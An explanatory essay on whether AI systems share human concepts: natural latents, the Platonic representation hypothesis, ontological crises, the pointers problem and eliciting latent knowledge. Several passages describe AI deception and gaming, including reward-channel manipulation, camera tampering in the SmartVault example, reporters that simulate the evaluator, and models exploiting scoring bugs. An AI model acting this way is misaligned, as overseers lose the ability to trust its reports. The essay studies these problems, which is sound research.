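Suppose two reviewers each mark half of the cases as risky and the rest as safe, and they agree 90 per cent of the time. Redundancy requires a function f₁ of the first verdict that always equals some function f₂ of the second. When the first reviewer says "risky", the second may say "risky" or "safe", so f₂ must give the same result for both words, and by the same reasoning so must f₁. Only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant can't explain why the reviewers agree so often. So there is no exact natural latent, and agents can explain the agreement in ways that don't translate into each other.

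| Agent | Latent variable | Explanation of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The risk of the case | Each reviewer misjudges it about 5.3% of the time |
| Bob | The first reviewer's verdict | The second reviewer departs from it 10% of the time |
| Carol | The second reviewer's verdict | The first reviewer departs from it 10% of the time |

All three models predict that both reviewers will say "risky" 45 per cent of the time, that both will say "safe" another 45 per cent, and that each of the two possible disagreements will occur 5 per cent of the time, so no amount of data on the verdicts could favour one model over the others. Yet if an engineer translates Bob's "risky" as Alice's "risky", the translation is wrong for about one case in 19.

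The models predict different effects of an intervention. If the bank ordered the first reviewer to mark every case as safe, Alice would expect the second reviewer's verdicts to stay the same, while Bob would expect the second reviewer to follow the first. An agent told to reduce risk might act on the case or on the reviewer, depending on which latent variable its goal refers to.

Information theorists have studied the same distinction since the 1970s. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) observes that two variables can be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common". Three quantities make this precise. The Gács–Körner common information, as *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains, is the most that a person could work out from either variable alone. Mutual information measures how much one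 variable reveals about the other. Wyner's common information is the least that a latent variable must contain to explain the whole dependence. For two fair bits that differ with probability a, *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives it as

C = 1 + h(a) − 2h((1 − √(1 − 2a)) / 2)

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. With a = 0.1, this comes to 0.87 bits.

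| Quantity, in bits | Records of one payment | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.53 |
| Wyner's common information | 1 | 0.87 |

An exact natural latent exists only when the first and last quantities are equal. They are equal for the payment records, assuming half of the payments clear.

Exact natural latents are rare outside such tidy examples, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let ε be the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable after someone sees only the less informative observable. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, knowing it leaves at most 2ε of uncertainty about Alice's. With two reviewers, ε is 0.30 bits and the bound is 0.60 bits, which is a weak guarantee for a variable that holds only one bit.

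With more evidence, the risk of the case can become very nearly a natural latent. If a panel of five replaces each reviewer, and each member independently misjudges the risk 5.3 per cent of the time, the panel's majority is wrong in only about 0.14 per cent of cases. ε then falls below 0.015 bits, and the bound falls to 0.03. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but colleagues with the same training may well make the same ones.

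### What the theorem assumes

The agents must agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables, and near agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output and input are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure. The first agent's natural latent nevertheless contains the whole million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty.

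Fifty bits is as much evidence as 50 fair coins all landing heads, so these agents have very different views of the channel, even though 50 bits is small next to a million. One reader replied that perhaps a small update should be able to overturn an agent's concepts, since a short report of a decisive experiment can overturn those of a group of researchers. The post also proves a bound for latent variables that an agent constructs in a particular way, though the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

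The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. Suppose Bob ignores which department a record came from and puts the two "cleared" entries in one group and the two reference numbers in another. These groups are already independent, so he needs no latent variable to explain them. He has the same data as Alice and makes the same predictions, but nothing in his model has to correspond to her concept.

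Finally, each agent's latent variable must explain all of the dependence between the observables. An agent that stores the probability of every combination of their values in a table can predict perfectly without any latent variable. People may also care about things that no single observation reveals. Redundancy then fails, and there is no guarantee.

It is also not yet clear how much the theory applies to current AI systems. In the comments on the online version of *Natural Latents*, one of its two authors tells a reader that anyone who tries to apply the work directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". The post also withdraws a claim that whenever a natural latent exists under a looser, probabilistic definition, one also exists under the stricter definition used in the theorem. The proof had a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

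### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts often converge in practice. As part of the evidence, they cite a 2024 paper in which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text or from images. A network gives similar vectors to inputs it treats as similar. Researchers can therefore compare an image model with a language model by giving one a set of photographs and the other their captions, then checking whether the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly.

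One common measure is mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each of n items, it finds the k items whose vectors lie closest in each model, and then averages the share that the two lists have in common:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ| / k

If each list has ten neighbours and the models typically share two of them, S is 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that such scores tend to rise as models become more capable.

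*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a score can also rise merely because the networks are larger. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

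Their correction shuffles the items so that each photograph goes with a random caption, then recalculates the best score. Repeating this many times gives a threshold c that scores seldom exceed by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure. For an original score S, it defines the calibrated score as (S − c) / (1 − c), or zero if S is below c. In an invented example, a small pair of networks with a score of 0.20 and a threshold of 0.05 gets 0.16 after calibration. A large pair with a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.13, so the apparent convergence was an effect of size.

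Gröger and colleagues found that most of the apparent convergence disappeared after calibration for measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors at once. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The team therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

You et al. reproduced the result for neighbours but interpret it differently. They point out that the earlier local measure ignored distances while the global ones used them, so the comparison changed two things at once. They therefore built a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also tended to rise with the models' capability, both for images with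 text and video with text. In their view, models converge on which things are related, near and far, and much less on the distances.

They tested distances by giving each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

where D and D′ are the two models' rescaled distances and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At the loosest setting, τ = 1, a distance twice as long in one model as in the other still earns a weight of 0.5. At the strictest, τ = 0.0001, a mismatch of 1 per cent earns practically nothing. Scores would fall at that setting for almost any pair of models, so the fall alone means little. The better evidence is that the upward trend with capability flattens as well.

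Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a real global trend. If they are right, global convergence is still an open question.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange the same texts in the same pattern, a program might be able to match the patterns without being told which vectors represent the same text. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) used this approach to line up the word vectors of two human languages without any translated texts, then built a bilingual dictionary from the result. The method worked even for distant pairs such as English and Chinese.

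*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) extends the idea to models that turn whole passages of text into vectors. Its program, vec2vec, learns to convert each model's vectors into a common space and from there into the other model's vectors. Its training data never pairs the two models' vectors for the same passage. In the test shown in the table, vec2vec translated another model's vectors into those of a model called GTR, then ranked 8,192 candidates by their closeness to each translated vector.

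| Method | Cosine similarity to the right vector | Right vector ranked first | Average rank of the right vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |

A random guess would give an average rank of about 4,100. Optimal transport, an established way of matching two sets of points, produced vectors that scored nearly as high as vec2vec's on cosine similarity, yet it almost never identified the right passage. A translation method can therefore have a high average similarity and still be wrong nearly every time.

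vec2vec's own result is strong evidence that these two models organise text in much the same way, since many wrong matchings were possible and the program found the right one. The test passages came from the same collection as the training passages, however, so this score doesn't establish how well the program handles unfamiliar kinds of text. It also matches vectors only with other vectors, which leaves Putnam's question about what any of them refer to where it was.

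### Why similar geometry does not settle whether a concept is shared

Suppose the policy agent and the execution agent are copies of one network with different instructions. Given the case files without those instructions, they produce identical vectors, so every measure of similarity between their vectors gives a perfect score. With their instructions, they still disagree about whether 260 of the 1,000 cases are "high-risk". The arrangement of the vectors determines which cases resemble each other, but it is compatible with many different boundaries between high-risk cases and the rest.

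An average score can also hide differences on the cases that matter. If a concept depends on ten unusual cases out of 1,000, the lists of neighbours for those cases contribute only 1 per cent of the score. Two models could treat those ten cases completely differently and still score about 0.99.

A low score doesn't prove much either. Suppose one model's vectors encode a case's risk and the language of its file, while another's encode the risk and the length of the file. A case could have few of the same neighbours in both models, because one groups French files together and the other groups long ones, even though both represent risk well.

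*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, proponents of the Platonic hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. For example, two image models might both group photographs of cows by their green backgrounds, in which case their agreement would come from the grass rather than the cows.

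To find out whether two models share the concept "high-risk", an engineer has to test that concept. One way is to train a simple classifier to identify high-risk cases from the first model's vectors, translate the second model's vectors into the first model's space, and run the classifier on them. The engineer then checks whether it labels the cases correctly, especially those that are concerning but not severe. If it does, the second model's vectors contain the information needed to identify high-risk cases, though that information may not affect the model's decisions or appear in its answers when someone asks about it.

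## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts differ from its principal's?

An agent can follow an instruction to reduce the number of high-risk cases only if something in its model of the world corresponds to "high-risk". If nothing does, the agent can't rank its plans by that goal until somebody translates the goal into the terms of its model. The problem is simplest to study in a single agent that replaces its model with a better one.

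### Ontological crises

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state that the agent's model allows. One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

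A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which every model has to predict. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, does this by seeking high values on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

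He proposes translating the utility function instead. His procedure covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world changes state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

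The procedure looks for a function φ that translates each new state into probabilities for the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into. A second function, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, translates in the other direction. If the translation is good, the agent can take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, and it will get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

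Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. The first two terms measure how well the old model can stand in for the new one, and the last two measure the reverse.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of a simple search program. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

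| New location | Old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the procedure's answer matches common sense. For the other goal, it assigns the new middle location half the value of location 2. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted the agent at location 2. If the reason was a power socket one step from the left end, the middle location is worthless, but the procedure can't account for this because the matrices contain no information about sockets.

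De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he leaves continuous models and changes of sensors to others. His requirement that only a model's structure should matter, not its labels, creates another limit. If swapping two old states leaves every probability in the old model unchanged, a translation scores the same when those states are swapped, and the procedure cannot determine which new state should inherit the utility. Putnam's permutations raised the same problem for reference.

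### The diamond maximiser

The classical agent's crisis can arise even when its goal looks exact. *Ontology identification*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. This goal sets aside the complexity of human values, but as Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* points out, an agent in a universe whose physical laws are unknown in advance still has to identify its goal in whatever model it ends up with.

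AIXI can't do this because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensor readings, and there is no general rule for identifying which parts of an arbitrary program represent diamonds. Rewarding it for pictures of diamonds would only lead it to put such pictures in front of its camera.

Suppose the designers of a diamond-making agent allow it only hypotheses in which the world consists of indivisible atoms, and program it to count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, none of its hypotheses represents the real universe directly. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that its world of indivisible atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in that imaginary outer world. It would place no value on the diamonds people had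 in mind, because those consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would redefine its goal to match. The page calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc's procedure is arguably one for very small models.

Rebinding can also force a choice that the original goal didn't cover. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons had no view on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. People face a harder version with chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make people care about one another. Knowing exactly which abilities chimpanzees have doesn't settle how much to care about them.

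The agent could ask its programmers, but its concept of a programmer may need rebinding too. The problem can also arise without new physics. A practical agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings rather than its atoms, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

### The pointers problem

In de Blanc's paper, one agent moves between two models. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) sets out the case where an agent and its principal each have their own model at the same time, and the goal is defined in the principal's model.

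Wentworth treats the principal as an ideal planner who maximises expected utility. The inputs to that utility are mostly latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people infer from what they see and hear. People care about the actual values of these variables, not only their own estimates. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily wants this to be true, even though they may never find out. But a latent variable is part of a person's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An agent that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain nothing for the goal to apply to.

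The obvious ways of learning a principal's goal run into this difficulty. Suppose an agent shows the compliance department summaries of two possible months and asks which is better. The department wants less money laundering, but it can rank the months only by what the summaries contain. If one summary leaves out laundering that took place, the department may prefer that month, and the agent may conclude that its principal wants crimes kept out of the summaries.

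The agent could instead describe its possible actions and ask the department to rank them. The department would then have to predict the results of each action, and some actions may not fit its model, much as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because the agent can't learn from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

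Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, so even an agent with a very different model would have a reason to form the concept of a tree. His later theorem with Lorell on natural latents states conditions under which such a translation must exist, but it can't supply a counterpart for ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that they really cared about respect for the dead, or may drop the goal altogether. The right translation therefore depends partly on how the principal would want to revise the goal, which the agent can't learn by comparing the two models.

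### Inferring a person's picture of the task

Even when both parties have the concept, the person may not be using it at the time. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle, when it is much more likely that they haven't noticed the lane.

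The observer in this example is using inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for working out what people want from what they do. Given a record ζ of a person's actions, the method estimates the reward function R that the person is pursuing:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), it assumes that the person plans, at least roughly, with an accurate model T of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues start from work by Ho and others, who found that people plan with a simplified picture of the task, called a construal, to save mental effort. They write T̃ for the model in that picture and estimate it together with the reward:

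P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice can get coffee at a bakery or at a fast-food restaurant. On some routes the bakery lies in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through buildings, and she may not know that they are unlocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she goes to the bakery on one day when the way is open, and to the restaurant on two days when the bakery is behind the buildings. When she thinks she can reach both places, she picks the one she likes less 10 per cent of the time. When she thinks she can reach only the restaurant, she always goes there.

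| What Alice prefers | Does she know that the buildings are unlocked? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the rows in which Alice knows about the buildings, so it gives a 90 per cent chance that she prefers fast food. If all four rows start out equally likely, joint inference gives an 83 per cent chance that she prefers the bakery. Without the trip on the open day, that chance would be only 36 per cent, because someone who is shut out of the bakery behaves the same way as someone who dislikes it.

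How much harm can the standard method do? Rane and colleagues take a bound from work by Viano and others on the difference in value, on the real task, between the behaviour that the two methods would recommend:

gap ≤ γ × |R|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here |R|ₘₐₓ is the largest reward or penalty for one step, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and the last term, the mismatch, is the largest difference between the real effects of an action and the effects the person expects. Someone who underestimates the chance of slipping on ice by five percentage points has a mismatch of 0.1. If γ is 0.9 and rewards and penalties are at most 1, the gap can't exceed 9 on a scale from −10 to 10.

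The formula gives only an upper limit, though Rane and colleagues read it as a sign that the risk grows quickly. For large misunderstandings, that limit is too high to rule anything out. For example, a person who thinks an open door is locked has a mismatch of 2, the highest possible. For any γ of 0.5 or more, the limit is then at least as large as the biggest gap the task could produce.

The simulations are therefore better evidence that the problem is real. Rane and colleagues modelled Alice's city as grid mazes with blue blocks, some with a pale notch that a person can walk through. One simulated walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one but ignored the notches, so it could reach the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly identified the preference for pink.

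The researchers then showed 100 people the same paths and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were open and which goal the walker preferred.

| Walker | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

People's judgements correlated with joint inference at 0.97 and with the standard method at 0.76. Each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the comparison is rough. The instructions also warned participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The study therefore shows that most people can allow for another person's understanding of a task when prompted, but it doesn't show how often they would think to do so themselves.

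In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and machines must agree on concepts before they can agree on values. For example, a young child and an adult may both want to share juice fairly, but the child thinks a tall glass holds more than a wide one containing the same amount, so they may disagree about which split is fair. The claim that concepts must come first seems too strong, since joint inference learns the concept and the value from the same behaviour.

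### Later work on people's simplified pictures

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned the question round. They assumed that the observer knows what a driver wants and tried to infer what the driver tends to overlook. In their model, the value of a picture C is the reward that the driver would actually get by planning with it, minus the number of objects in it:

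value(C) = V(π_C) − |C|

A driver overtaking on a motorway should therefore picture the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but not a car parked at the roadside. The model also includes habits, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may be less likely to notice ice.

In one test, a simulated driver with a habit of ignoring ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues let the standard method explain this with an invented bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The resulting driver was much more erratic than the original, mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes never reached its destination. So besides attributing the wrong goal to a person, the standard method may sometimes have no goal available that reproduces what the person did.

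Banerjee and colleagues also placed simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, and recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. In a simpler test world, habits with serious consequences were harder to detect. Ignoring a parked car is so dangerous that the simulated drivers usually noticed it whatever their habits were. The method has not yet been tried on human drivers, and in these tests the goal is already known.

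Both studies depend on Ho's account of how people simplify. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes a competing account, in which people build up their picture of the world while they plan. It compares the two accounts on Ho's data, in which participants revealed obstacles by moving a mouse over them. The new model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 in one experiment and 0.95 in another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's. An observer that uses a wrong account of human planning to infer what people want from their behaviour may misread them, just as the standard method does.

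An agent can also ask people how they understand the situation instead of inferring it. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes moves that a person and an AI system could use during a task to compare how they understand the situation and which concepts and priorities they are applying.

### Have language models dissolved the problem?

De Blanc's agent and the diamond maximiser get their goals from a formula that a programmer wrote. A language model learns what people mean by "diamond" and "fair" from vast amounts of human writing, so some people think most of the problem has gone away.

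Matthew Barnett makes a careful version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had warned about machines that carry out a wish too literally, like Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, being able to say on request which outcomes are good, and caring about those outcomes. He accepts that MIRI never doubted the first and always worried about the third. But he argues that MIRI also expected it to be hard to get a machine to say which outcomes are good, and that GPT-4 had largely managed it. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. Developers could, in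 principle, use such answers as the value function that nobody had been able to write by hand.

Barnett doesn't claim in that essay that GPT-4 cares about human values. He goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he calls it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour generalises as a person's would than that GPT-4 merely understands morality.

Other writers give reasons why an agent that understands what people want might also be motivated to do it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model chooses each step of a plan because it is plausible in context, and that the model learned what is plausible from text shaped by its writers' values. Almost any human author would find a plan to turn the world into paperclips absurd, so the paper puts the probability of a model choosing it at zero. That estimate is too confident, because developers also train models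 to score well on tasks, which rewards any method that raises the score. METR has found models exploiting bugs in scoring code while aware that users didn't want this.

*BACH-V* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a model's representation of a value is connected to its behaviour. The study trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise human values in abstract descriptions. It then used what the probes had found to steer the model's decisions in concrete situations. But this doesn't show how much the representation influences the model without steering.

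On the other side, MIRI's researchers say that an AI can grasp a concept without being guided by it, and that getting the concept to guide the AI is the hard part. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, uses evolution as an example. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but knowing this doesn't make them object to contraception. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they wouldn't expect an AI to acquire a preference just because its training data mentions the concept. The data includes the idea that free people should get what they want, but it also includes a great many other ideas.

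Tests of current models support the distinction, though less strongly than they may seem to. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about their values and 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The values the models reported correlated at only 0.3 with the values behind their choices, but the figure for 55 human participants was 0.4, so people show a similar gap. Models also did worse when told to hold a given value than when told to select the option that expressed it. This comparison is a closer test of the gap between grasping a concept and acting on it, and the drop was at most 6.6 per cent.

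An agent can also fail to act on what it knows because it lacks skill. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude correctly identified all 455 beliefs of characters in a set of stories, but it found the best plan for the character in only 309 of the 455 cases. Nothing suggests that it didn't care about the characters. A model could also score well on such a test without using its knowledge of anyone's beliefs, because a plan based on the real situation alone would have been the best one from the character's point of view 96 per cent of the time.

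The remaining objection is that ordinary human concepts may not be precise enough, even if a model is guided by them. Everyday usage settles whether a wedding ring contains a diamond but not the carbon-14 question, and a powerful agent may create cases that nobody has had to name. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) argues that an approximate account of what people value is almost never good enough once an agent optimises for it. Suppose an agent searches through 10,000 plans, ten of them excellent, and a language model judges each one. The model recognises all ten but wrongly approves 1 per cent of the rest. It judges 99 per cent of the plans correctly, yet about 100 of the 110 it approves are bad. An agent that picks an approved plan at random will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

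Barnett replies that MIRI, in its early essays, asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make, and that a higher standard is unreasonable. This seems a fair reading of those essays. But an ordinary person's judgement is reliable partly because other people seldom search thousands of plans for one that will fool that person.

Wentworth's distinction between what people value and their estimate of it also applies when a model's answers are used as a value function. The model receives only a description of an outcome, just as the compliance department saw only a summary of the month. An agent rewarded for the model's approval therefore has a reason to make the description more favorable, even if the model's concept of "money laundering" is perfectly accurate.

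## Can an AI system be trained to report what it knows in human terms?

A principal who suspects that a description has been made to look good could ask the system what really happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked whether developers can train a system to answer such questions honestly when they can't check the answers. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking, though the system itself may well have the information.

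### The guarded diamond

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly.

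Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce videos that look fine. But to correctly predict video of a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

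They train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. This training could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the scene into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks through those points for the diamond.
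- The human simulator uses only the actions and the video. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| Scene | Evaluator | Direct translator | Human simulator | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Included |
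| A robber hangs a photograph over the lens, which slips, and takes the diamond | No | No | No | Included |
| A robber leaves a fake that no person could detect | Yes | No | Yes | Left out |

Both reporters get a perfect score on the first three scenes, and a million more scenes like those would not distinguish between the reporters. The fourth scene would, but people would label it wrongly. If it were included in the training data with the label "yes", training would favour the human simulator.

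Better labels can expose some reporters that merely simulate a person, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the scene wrong, but one that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100, would get it right. That second reporter would still fail if the system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

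Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. A method that fails this demanding test offers no guarantee, but it may still work in practice. They consider only clear-cut questions and set aside borderline ones, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the agent's environment with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others and some variables represent the agent's decisions and rewards.

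An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable in question. It is honest if it matches the agent's own best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

where o is what the agent observes and P is the probability in the agent's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will occasionally make an honest decision that is false. For an agent with enough information and a good enough model, however, Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide in almost all environments of the kind they study. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

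Such training is difficult because an evaluator has to decide which answers are correct. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator". This is a broader name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a machine.

One of their theorems covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict these mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Always overlooking a certain kind of fake would be a predictable mistake, but occasionally pressing the wrong button might not be. The theorem assumes that answers don't affect the world they describe, which would be false for a vault where the reporter's answer decides which plan goes ahead.

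Their main theorem applies even to an evaluator who is perfect during training. It has four assumptions:

1. The training reward goes to answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
3. The evaluator makes mistakes in at least one other situation.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

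The conclusion is that the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, let D be the agent's answer, Y the right answer and E the evaluator's answer. In training, E always equals Y, so the same answers achieve the goals D = Y and D = E. An agent that pursues D = E everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model supports a different one. In the vault example, the first three rows of the table are the training situations, and the two goals diverge in the fourth.

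The proof is short because the fourth assumption nearly implies the conclusion. If a method may return any agent with a perfect record, it may return a bad one. The theorem assigns no probability to this outcome, so it would hold whether training produced a dishonest agent once in a million runs or nearly every time. Someone could accept the theorem and still correctly expect ordinary training to favour honesty. But because indifference depends on what the developers know, a tendency towards honesty would give them no assurance until they had evidence of it.

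The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than an agent's behaviour. Two agents that give the same answers may work differently inside, and developers who could see the difference would no longer have to be indifferent between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could provide feedback during training, but they offer no solution.

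### When the ontologies differ too

The theorem assumes that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues list this as a limitation, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question. The agent may therefore be dishonest even when its ontology matches the evaluator's perfectly, and a mismatch adds a second problem.

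Suppose the predictor represents only atoms. One translator takes "the diamond is in the room" to mean that the diamond's atoms are in the room. Another also requires them to form a single crystal. The two agree on every scene with an intact diamond. But if the vault's machinery grinds the diamond to dust and leaves it on the floor, the first translator reports that the diamond is still there. It reads the predictor's calculations accurately but mistranslates them, which is a different failure from simulating the evaluator, who would see the dust and answer no. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which a translation exists, but the developers would still have to find the right one.

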